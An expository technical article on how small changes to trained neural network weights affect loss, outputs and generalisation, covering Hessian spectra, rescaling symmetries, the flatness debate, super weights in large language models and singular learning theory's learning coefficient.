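# How small changes to a trained neural network's parameters change what it does

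## What is perturbed, and what counts as a qualitative change?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Image classifiers have millions of weights, and large language models have billions or more. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples. The trained weights can be described as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and this point often moves again after training. Engineers round the weights to save memory, researchers add random noise to them, and companies train finished networks further on new data. Some of these changes leave the network's behaviour as it was, while others of the same size stop the network from working or lead later training to a different solution. Explaining the difference requires a little calculus and a clear statement of what was perturbed and what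 changed as a result.

### Weights, loss and descent

Most networks are chains of layers. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds another vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*. The entries of these matrices and added vectors are the weights, written collectively as w. The weights determine the function the network computes, but Petersen and Zech (2025) note in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that more than one choice of w typically yields the same function. For example, exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes w but not the function.

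The loss, L(w), is the number that training is meant to lower. For a network that predicts quantities, it is often the squared error averaged over examples. The empirical loss is the average over the training sample, and the population loss is the average over the distribution the sample was drawn from. A network can do well on one and badly on the other.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one small step, w ← w − h∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and h is a small step size. In practice the gradient comes from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At a critical point the gradient is zero and plain descent stops. What the loss looks like close to a critical point w* depends, to a first approximation, on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives:

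L(w* + δ) ≈ L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H give the curvature along each of its principal directions. If all are positive, the critical point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If any eigenvalue is zero, the critical point is degenerate, and the formula doesn't determine how the loss changes in the corresponding direction.

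A solution is a minimum of the loss, or a connected set of minima, where training can settle. Its basin is the region of weights from which descent leads to it.

### A network with two weights

One very small network shows most of this. It has one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = abx.

The first weight turns the input x into the hidden value ax, and the second turns that into the output. Suppose the correct answer for x is always cx, for some fixed target slope c. The squared error is then x²(ab − c)², and averaging over inputs only changes the constant in front. Without the constant, the loss is

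L(a, b) = (ab − c)².

Its gradient, (2b(ab − c), 2a(ab − c)), vanishes wherever ab = c and also at the origin.

When c = 1, the case that Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) work through in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, the minima form the hyperbola ab = 1. It has two separate smooth branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The origin is a saddle, where the loss falls along the diagonal a = b and rises along a = −b. On the hyperbola the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + b²), so the loss is level along the curve and rises quadratically across it. It is level along the curve because changes such as doubling a and halving b leave ab unchanged.

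With c = 0 the loss is a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The minima are now the two axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, the Hessian at these minima still has one zero and one positive eigenvalue. At the origin both eigenvalues are zero, but the loss is not constant around it, since at (s, s) it equals s⁴. A zero eigenvalue can therefore mean that the loss is constant in that direction or that it rises more slowly than quadratically, and the Hessian alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

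So changing the target c from 0 to any other value, however small, separates the two crossing lines into two smooth curves. When c = 0.0001, solutions far from the origin hardly move; at a = 1, b goes from 0 to 0.0001. Near the crossing they move over a hundred times as far, because the closest points of the new curves are √(2c), or about 0.014, from the origin. The origin changes from a minimum to a saddle, but its loss is only c², a hundred-millionth. The set of exact minima therefore changes shape abruptly, while the set of weights with loss below one millionth is still one connected cross. Whether the change matters in practice depends on how small a difference in loss the training can resolve.

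When a network has more weights than data points, the set of weights that fit the data exactly is usually smooth. Cooper (2018) proves this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, for squared error and smooth activation functions. With n weights and d data points, an exact fit must satisfy d equations in n unknowns. Cooper shows that the zero-loss set, if it is not empty, is a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. Where the gradients of the d equations are also linearly independent, the Hessian has exactly d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The two-weight network with a single data point has n = 2 and d = 1, so its zero-loss set is a smooth curve unless the label c is 0.

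Crossings can still matter. Slope 0 is exceptional among all real numbers, but it is the slope the data give when the output does not depend on the input. Language models also tend to train on more tokens (words or fragments of words) than they have weights, so the theorem does not cover them.

### Three ways to perturb a network

The word "perturbation" covers three different operations, and results about one often fail for another.

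*Moving the weights while the loss function stays fixed.* This is what added noise and rounding do. The outputs depend continuously on the weights, so a small enough move always has a small effect. Petersen and Zech give a bound for this. Take a network whose activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, with k hidden layers, no layer wider than d, n weights in all, and no weight larger than B (itself at least 1). For inputs between −1 and 1, moving every weight by at most δ changes each output by at most

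(2Bd)ᵏ · n · δ.

With three hidden layers, a width of 100 throughout and B = 1, the factor multiplying δ is about 3 × 10¹¹. The bound is true but almost useless for prediction, because it covers the worst possible direction at the worst possible weights.

*Deforming the loss.* The weights stay fixed while the loss surface changes. New data, a new objective, or stronger weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) will all deform the loss. Changing c does too, as does adding λ(a² + b²) to (ab − 1)². For any λ between 0 and 1, this added term replaces the two curves of minima with two points, a = b = ±√(1 − λ). A network that was on either curve is no longer at a minimum, even though its weights have not changed.

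If training continues after the weights are moved, the change that matters is in where descent ends up. Lejay and colleagues show that continuous descent in the two-weight network never changes the quantity a² − b², so the starting point fixes the curve the weights follow. It follows, for c = 1, that every start with a + b > 0 ends on the positive branch and every start with a + b < 0 ends on the negative one. The line a + b = 0 is the border between the two basins. Early in training, for example at (0.01, 0), a push of 0.008 in the right direction crosses this line, while at the solution (1, 1) crossing it takes a push of more than 1.4.

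Something similar happens in networks of realistic size. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, perturbed one, and trained both to the end with identical random choices, so that only the perturbation could make the copies diverge. They then measured the loss barrier, the largest excess loss on the straight line through weight space between the two final networks. For a small image classifier, ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large perturbations, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier. But longer training does not always bring stability. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT, the checkpoint with the most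 prior training had the largest barriers on two of the tasks.

Requiring that two points have no barrier between them is stricter than requiring that they share a basin as defined above. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the same branch of ab = 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.32. Points in different basins can also compute the same function, since both branches of the hyperbola give f(x) = x. Kwok and colleagues looked for a related symmetry by reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. They take this as a sign of real functional differences, though they grant that a better matching method might find an alignment theirs missed.

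Fine-tuning trains a network further on new data. It combines two of these operations, because it changes the loss and then descends the new loss, starting from the parameters the network already has.

### Loss, outputs, algorithm, solutions

Loss and outputs vary continuously with the weights, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights cannot make them jump. A qualitative change therefore has to be a change in something with discrete cases, such as which basin the weights are in, whether the minima form one connected set or two, which of two rules a network follows, or which word a language model ranks first. It matters which of four quantities an experiment tracks, because each can change while another stays the same.

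Changing a network's parameters can change its outputs on new inputs without changing its training loss. Consider a game in which a player must move left or right to reach a coin. A linear network receives two inputs: x₁ is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and x₂ is always 1. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive output means "go right". Suppose the coin is on the right in every training example. Then the only training input is (1, 1), with target 1, and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 have zero loss. With weights (1, 0), the network follows the coin, while with weights (0, 1) it always goes right. When the coin is on the left, their outputs are −1 and +1. The weights can move gradually from (1, 0) to (0, 1) along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 with the training loss at zero throughout.

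This is a simpler version of a failure that Levine describes. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to move right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody could tell until the coin moved. A held-out test from the training distribution could not have exposed the failure.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the weights of a two-layer linear network can change arbitrarily along input directions absent from the training data without affecting any training output. They made the same kind of change to nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. Test error didn't change on clean images but rose when they added noise to the inputs, because the noise reached directions that training had not constrained.

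The internal algorithm, meaning the intermediate steps by which a network gets from input to output, can also change while the network's behavior stays the same. Braun and colleagues altered a digit classifier until a plot of its hidden activations on 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Not every internal difference counts as a new algorithm. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network makes the hidden value ten times larger, but the network still does the same multiplication. The change does make the network more sensitive to further perturbation. If independent noise of variance σ² is added to each weight, the average loss is σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴, so for small noise the second network's loss is about fifty times the first's.

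Perturbing the weights can thus reveal differences between networks that don't appear in their outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) does this with small networks that draw pictures. Two of them draw the same butterfly. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selection, and the other was trained with SGD. Sweeping their weights along random directions revealed a clear difference in how they organise the image internally.

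Last, the set of available solutions can change while a given network's loss and outputs do not. If the coin from earlier appears on the left in a small fraction ε of the examples, the whole line of solutions collapses to the single point (1, 0), however small ε is. A network already at (1, 0) is unaffected. The loss of a network at (0, 1) rises only from 0 to 4ε, but the network is no longer at a minimum. It may take a long time to leave, because the curvature along the old line is 4ε and descent there slows in proportion, so a training run of finite length may not reach the remaining solution.

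Three bodies of theory cover different parts of this question. Work on loss geometry examines how steeply the loss rises in each direction from a particular solution, such as one point on ab = c. Singular learning theory describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero, a rate given by the learning coefficient. Catastrophe theory describes what happens to the minima and saddles as a control parameter such as c varies, and which of the resulting changes (bifurcations) keep their form under every further small disturbance.

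## Why do some weight changes do nothing while others break the network?

A trained network can keep working after noise shifts all its weights, yet fail after a much smaller change in a particular direction. Near a minimum of the loss, the Hessian accounts for most of this difference.

### The second-order estimate

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a small displacement δ of the weights raises the loss by about

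½δᵀHδ = ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … + λₙδₙ²).

Here λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of H, and δᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th principal direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are stiff and, at least by this formula, those with eigenvalues at or near zero are flat.

Now let δ be random, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each weight. Noise of this kind has the same variance in every direction, so each δᵢ² averages σ², and the average rise in loss is about

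½σ²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) = ½σ² tr H.

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the eigenvalues. In the two-weight network it equals 2(a² + b²). This accounts for all of the average loss given earlier except the σ⁴, which comes from terms the quadratic formula leaves out.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 in ten principal directions and 0.0001 in all the others. The curvatures add up to about 1,100 (the trace of the Hessian). Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight moves the weights a total distance of about 10 and raises the loss by 0.055 on average. A step of length 0.1 along one of the ten high-curvature directions is a hundred times shorter, but it raises the loss by 0.5, about nine times as much. The same step along one of the other directions raises the loss by 0.0000005.

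### Where flat directions come from

Many flat directions exist because different weights can compute the same function. The simplest such symmetry is exchanging two neurons, but this produces a copy of the network elsewhere in weight space, usually far away, so it doesn't make any direction flat by itself.

Rescaling produces flat directions. For any α > 0, a ReLU satisfies max(αz, 0) = α·max(z, 0), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α doesn't change the network's output. Since α can vary continuously, each hidden neuron has a curve of weights that all give the same output. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) show in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* that this holds for any feed-forward wiring. The gradient is always perpendicular to these curves, so continuous gradient descent without weight decay never changes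 the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The constant a² − b² in the two-weight network is the simplest case.

Other parts of a network have symmetries too. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix has no effect. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an attention layer compares words through the product of two matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse preserves that product. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* studies these symmetries in networks that use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU but without its rescaling symmetry.

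Some flat directions appear only at special settings of the weights. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, they compute the same feature, so their outgoing weights can change without affecting the output as long as their sum stays the same.

All these changes preserve the function on every possible input. Other directions are flat only because the training data lack the inputs on which they would matter. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training example, its incoming weights can change a little without affecting the training loss, but a new input may activate the neuron. The line w₁ + w₂ = 1 in the coin game is flat for the same reason, and so in general are many of the n − d directions with zero eigenvalues in Cooper's theorem. Testing the network on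 inputs unlike its training data can reveal movement along these directions.

A direction can also be exactly flat without belonging to a symmetry that holds throughout weight space. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives an example with h inputs, two hidden layers of h ReLU neurons each, and one output. Suppose every weight and bias (added number) in the second layer is positive. That layer's inputs are never negative, so its ReLUs never set anything to zero, and its matrix affects the output only through its product with the output weights. Any small change to the matrix that keeps this product the same leaves the output unchanged on every input. With h = 100, the network has 20,301 weights. Rescaling gives 200 flat directions, while these changes to the matrix give 9,900. Arjevani proves that the Hessian has at least 9,900 zero eigenvalues at almost every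 such point, whatever the data. The condition is demanding because all 10,100 weights and biases in the second layer must be positive. Replacing ReLU with GELU, which is curved, removes these extra zero eigenvalues.

### What the spectra of trained networks look like

Since the 1990s, measurements of trained networks have generally found that most eigenvalues of the Hessian lie close to zero and a few lie far from the rest. In classifiers, the number of these outliers is close to the number of classes.

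One explanation is that too little data leaves many directions in weight space unconstrained, as in Cooper's theorem. Arjevani objects that the cluster of Hessian eigenvalues near zero persists when examples far outnumber weights, and also appears in the Hessian of the population loss. Another approach treats the Hessian as a large random matrix. This reproduces the broad shape of the spectrum, but the theory usually assumes very large networks, and the same pattern appears in tiny ones.

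Arjevani's explanation starts from a slightly altered, more symmetric version of the problem. The symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal and many others to be zero. Returning to the original problem breaks the symmetry and splits the equal eigenvalues. One example is a network that separates two clouds of points and has 18 weights, including two output biases. Without the biases, it has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal nonzero ones. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs, one of which becomes the two visible outliers, and brings the number of zero eigenvalues to 12 out of 18.

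With 15 clouds, the symmetric version places their centres at right angles to one another. Only 29 of its eigenvalues stay away from zero as the network grows. Moving the centres back to random positions splits a group of 14 equal eigenvalues into 14 separate outliers, which would explain why the number of outliers follows the number of classes. The detailed proofs cover three-layer ReLU networks on simple artificial data. Arjevani extends the idea to convolutional networks and transformers, mostly in outline, so for large language models it remains a promising hypothesis.

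Measured spectra also need careful interpretation. The sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues depend on how one measures distance between weights, but the number of zero eigenvalues does not. For ReLU networks, the standard software can also give the wrong curvature. Arjevani considers the average of max(X − w, 0), where X is a standard normal variable. For any single X, the graph of max(X − w, 0) against w is two straight pieces meeting at a kink. Automatic differentiation ignores the kink and gives a second derivative of zero, but the average is a smooth curve whose second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.4.

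### What curvature leaves out

The Hessian is zero at x = 0 both when the loss is x⁴ and when it is constant, as in the two-weight network with c = 0. Gaussian noise of variance σ² raises the loss by 3σ⁴ on average in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. If the permitted excess loss is 10⁻⁸, x can move by 0.01 when the loss is x⁴, by about 0.00014 when it is ½x², and without limit when it is constant. The learning coefficient is different in each of these three cases.

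The curvature of the average loss is also a poor guide to how the loss on individual examples changes. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, takes three training examples with the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. From there, raising the score of label 1 by a small amount t lowers the loss on each of the first two examples by about t/3 and raises it on the third by about 2t/3. These changes cancel in the average, so the gradient of the average loss is zero, but each example's loss still changes in proportion to t, not t². An earlier robustness guarantee, which bounded how much a change to the input could raise the loss, left out this first-order effect. When Opazo changed the input by 1%, the loss on one example rose over 210 times as much as the guarantee allowed.

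Rescaling creates a different difficulty, which Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) worked out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two layers with a ReLU between them. The function stays the same when θ₁ becomes αθ₁ and θ₂ becomes θ₂/α, so

L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂).

Differentiating both sides twice gives the Hessian at the rescaled point. The block of second derivatives for the first layer is divided by α², the block for the second layer is multiplied by α², and the mixed block stays the same.

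The two-weight network with target slope 1 shows the size of the effect. On the curve ab = 1, the second derivatives of (ab − 1)² are 2b² for a, 2a² for b, and 2 for the mixed term. At (1, 1) all of them equal 2, and the eigenvalues are 0 and 4. At (10, 0.1), where α = 10, the derivatives are 0.02, 200 and 2, and the eigenvalues are 0 and about 200. The sharpness has grown fiftyfold, but the function hasn't changed. Inserting a ReLU makes no difference here if a and the inputs are positive. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling any minimum with a nonzero Hessian by a suitable α makes the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

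Measuring volume doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues also prove that the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its minimum value has infinite volume whenever neither layer is zero. In the two-weight network, this region contains a strip along the hyperbola, and the strip's width shrinks like 1/a, too slowly for its area to be finite.

The networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, so they do equally well on new data even though the curvature is 4 for the first and 200 for the second. Curvature therefore can't explain how well they generalize, but it does predict their different sensitivity to noise, and it affects further training. Along a direction of curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − hλ, where h is the step size, so the weights move away from the minimum once h exceeds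 2/λ. This limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports a similar effect in larger networks, where rescaling produced gradients large enough to move SGD away from the solution.

### The flatness debate

Dinh and colleagues were responding to a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) divides that explanation into two assumptions. The first is that minima generalise better when perturbing their weights does little harm, and the second is that gradient descent favours large-volume minima, which are the flat ones.

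Defenders of flatness have mostly replied with measures that rescaling doesn't change. For two layers, the trace after rescaling is tr H₁₁/α² + α² tr H₂₂, where H₁₁ and H₂₂ are the blocks for each layer. Its minimum over α is 2√(tr H₁₁ · tr H₂₂), which is 4 everywhere on the hyperbola. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) develops a scale-invariant measure of this kind for deeper networks. Other researchers use the Fisher information matrix to measure a step by how much it changes the network's output probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews and extends this approach.

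Such a measure may still miss symmetries that its designers didn't consider. Flatness and generalisation correlate only weakly in transformers, and Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attribute this to the richer symmetries of attention. They redefine sharpness on a space in which equivalent weights count as one point. Opazo found a related fault in a measure called relative flatness, which combines curvature with the size of the weights. The softmax symmetry doesn't affect the exact measure, but it does affect the upper bound that researchers use instead because it is easier to compute. Fixing one class's row of weights at zero, a standard convention, gives the same predictions as subtracting the mean row from every row, but on average it doubles the bound. When Opazo used the bound as a training penalty, it pushed equivalent networks towards different functions. Subtracting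 the mean row first corrected this.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers a different defence. It uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error on new data by comparing the trained weights, with noise added, to a distribution chosen before training. These bounds combine sharpness with the size of the weights. Rescaling that lowers one often raises the other, so the combination is harder to manipulate, though rescaling can still change it. The two-weight network has no such trade-off, because the trace is exactly twice the squared length of the weight vector, so both are lowest where a = b or a = −b.

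Removing the symmetries doesn't settle whether flatness helps. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the worst loss in a small ball around the current weights, has improved results across many architectures and datasets. Yet *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that in some convex problems, a version of this method reaches a flat minimum that generalises worse than the one ordinary gradient descent finds. The standard version of sharpness-aware minimisation can even end at a minimum that isn't flat. On artificial tasks, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat networks that generalise perfectly. The evidence supports flatness as a sometimes useful guide to performance on new data, but a flat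 minimum is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

### Single weights that ruin a language model

*SparseGPT* (2023) removed around 100 billion weights from large language models with more than 170 billion, with little effect on accuracy. The effect depends heavily on which weights are removed. In one of these models, OPT-175B, deleting the smallest weights caused serious damage once more than 10% were gone, while SparseGPT could remove up to 60% without such damage. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) also found, across several model families, that a small subset of parameters is influential while the vast majority hardly matter.

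In the most extreme cases, setting a single weight to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text. When Yu, Wang and colleagues did this in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), perplexity (roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step) rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, the weight is in an early layer, in the matrix that carries a feed-forward block's output back to the rest of the network. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, only slightly harmed the model.

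The super weight produces one enormous hidden value, which later layers carry forward regardless of the prompt. This value lowers the probability of common function words such as "the", which would otherwise displace more meaningful words. The input to the super weight is also unusually large, which helps explain its influence. A weight w that multiplies a hidden value z contributes wz to the next layer, so the curvature of the loss along w is z² times its curvature with respect to that contribution. Making z 100 times larger therefore makes the curvature along w 10,000 times larger, if the other factor stays the same.

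Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models, removing between one and six weights from each:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on four-choice science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
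| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

They also tested five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. The comparison is weak because they chose the largest weights in the relevant matrices of those five models, whereas Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in the hidden values. The five models may have super weights that this search missed.

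Subramanian and colleagues then found evidence that influential weights are not always good ones to adjust on their own. They froze almost all of OLMo-1B's weights and trained only 4,096 positions identified as super weights. Accuracy fell from about 61% to 26%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from about 61% to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

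Super weights seem to be rarer in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Wesel (2025) tested four of these models in *Language models are getting harder to kill*. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when it lost its candidate super weights, and even then it did better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Wesel suggests that spreading the work across subnetworks prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but hasn't tested this directly.

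Averaging over random directions misses super weights because random noise is spread across all the weights. In a model with n weights, a random displacement of length r typically moves any particular weight by about r/√n. With seven billion weights that is r/84,000, whereas a displacement of the same length applied to one weight alone moves it by r. Stronger noise doesn't help much, because it damages the ordinary weights first. In OLMo-1B, the weights at the super-weight positions that Subramanian and colleagues tracked had an average size of 0.206, about 58 times that of their neighbours. Noise as large as those neighbours would overwhelm them, but it would typically change a weight of 0.206 by less than 2%. If the loss were quadratic in that weight, the noise would do about 1/3,400 of the damage that setting it to zero would do.

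## How does singular learning theory measure the freedom around a solution?

A loss of x⁴ and a constant loss have the same Hessian at x = 0, but only the constant loss stays the same as x moves away from 0. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built from Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry, distinguishes them by volume. It measures how much of the weight space around a solution has a loss within a small tolerance of the solution's loss, and how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

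### Volume near a minimum

From here on, d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. Let w* be a minimum of the population loss, and take a small ball around w* in which no weights have a lower loss. V(ε) is the volume of the weights in this ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. If the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point, then as ε goes to zero

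V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, which leaves the weights more freedom. When m = 1 and ε is already small, halving ε adds about λ bits to the number needed to specify the weights precisely enough.

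With one or two weights, V(ε) takes only a line or two of integration:

| Loss | Region | V(ε) | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | near 0 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | near 0 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | near (0, 0) | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab − c)², c > 0 | a between 1 and 2 | (2 log 2) ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | a and b between −1 and 1 | (4 + 2 log(1/ε)) ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
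| a⁴b² | a and b between −1 and 1 | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

When every direction has positive curvature, as with w² and a² + b², the permitted set is roughly an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 whatever the curvatures are. A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different functions and the Fisher information matrix always has full rank. Every solution of a regular model has λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller, and its value depends on the data.

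The two-weight network has λ = 1/2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have λ = 1. For each a, the permitted values of b fill an interval of length 2√ε/a, so the permitted area is proportional to √ε. Only movement across the curve ab = c raises the loss, and that one direction contributes 1/2. In general, if the minima form a smooth set and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, λ is half the number of positive Hessian eigenvalues.

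When c = 0, the minima cross at the origin. λ is still 1/2, but the multiplicity m changes because the arms of the cross widen where they meet, which produces the factor log(1/ε). Moving the target slope c from 0 to 0.0001 therefore lowers m from 2 to 1. Near the origin, the two cases differ noticeably only when ε is below about c².

In a slightly different network, λ itself depends on c. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a hidden neuron that raises its input to a power. If it squares the input, then f(x) = b(ax)² and the loss is proportional to (a²b − c)². λ is 1/2 for any nonzero c but falls to 1/4 at c = 0, where the loss is proportional to a⁴b².

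When the loss is a product of powers, λ is one over the largest exponent, and m is the number of weights that have this exponent. Other losses first need new coordinates. For a² + b², substituting b = av turns the loss into a²(1 + v²) and the area element da db into |a| da dv. A factor |a|^q in the volume element changes the value from 1/(2k) to (q + 1)/(2k), where 2k is the power of a in the loss. Here q = 1 and 2k = 2, so λ = 1, as in the table. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist for every analytic loss, so λ is always rational. Finding these coordinates for a realistic network is usually intractable.

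Smooth invertible changes of coordinates multiply small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so they don't change λ. Rescaling the weights can therefore change the curvature but not λ. For example, the networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have different curvatures, but both have λ = 1/2. This means λ doesn't reflect the second network's greater sensitivity to noise, which appears only in the constant c.

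The constant can matter more than the exponent at any ε used in practice. Compare the losses x² and 10⁸x⁴, which have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁴, x can move by 0.01 under the first and only 0.001 under the second, even though the second has the lower λ. The order reverses only when ε is below 10⁻⁸.

A low λ also doesn't show that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w, between 0 and 1, that mixes a simple function (with share w⁸) and a random lookup table (with share 1 − w⁸). The lookup table has the lower λ, 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the simple function. The researchers acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that λ measures how precisely the weights of this particular model must be set.

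### The free energy formula

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution φ(w) over the weights and multiplies it by the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of an example, as it is for most classifiers and language models, that probability is exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the empirical loss. The total posterior weight of a region B, before normalisation, is

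Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over B,

and the free energy of the region is F = −log Z. Regions with low free energy hold most of the posterior weight. Watanabe's formula, applied to a small region around w*, is

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows.

The terms in the formula come from the volume law. Nearly all the posterior probability lies where the excess loss is about 1/n or less, because exp(−n × excess) is close to zero when the excess is far above 1/n. This region has volume V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and each point in it has a likelihood of roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)). Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula, with −log c included in the bounded error.

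The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data, and it grows in proportion to n. The second is a penalty for having to set the weights precisely. It grows far more slowly, in proportion to log n. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so each unit of λ adds as much as an extra loss of 0.0000138 per example. The third term slightly reduces the total for solutions with m above 1. In the two-weight network with target slope 0 and a million examples, the last two terms add up to 6.9 on an axis away from the origin and 4.3 at the origin, where the axes cross.

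Older versions of the formula had d/2 in place of λ, plus ½ log det H, which is minus infinity whenever the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that λ also determines a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data, which is λ/n to leading order.

### Assumptions that real networks strain

The volume law requires only that the loss be analytic, but the free energy formula requires further conditions. Lau and colleagues stress that the usual conditions are sufficient but often not necessary.

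One condition is that the log-probability of the data must depend analytically on the weights. Networks with tanh or GELU activations can satisfy this, but a ReLU is not analytic at its kink. Averaging over inputs can remove the kink from the population loss, as it did for max(X − w, 0), but the condition applies before the averaging. Even so, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists an exact learning coefficient for ReLU activations among earlier results by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi.

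Another condition, called relatively finite variance, has two parts. First, all weights that reach the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions. Second, for any other weights, the log-probability under the best predictions minus the log-probability under theirs must have an average square no more than a fixed multiple of its average. Both parts hold automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether they hold with real data. The first part fails, for example, for a model whose two outputs always form a point on a circle when the correct answer is always the centre. Every point on the circle has the same loss, but each is a different prediction.

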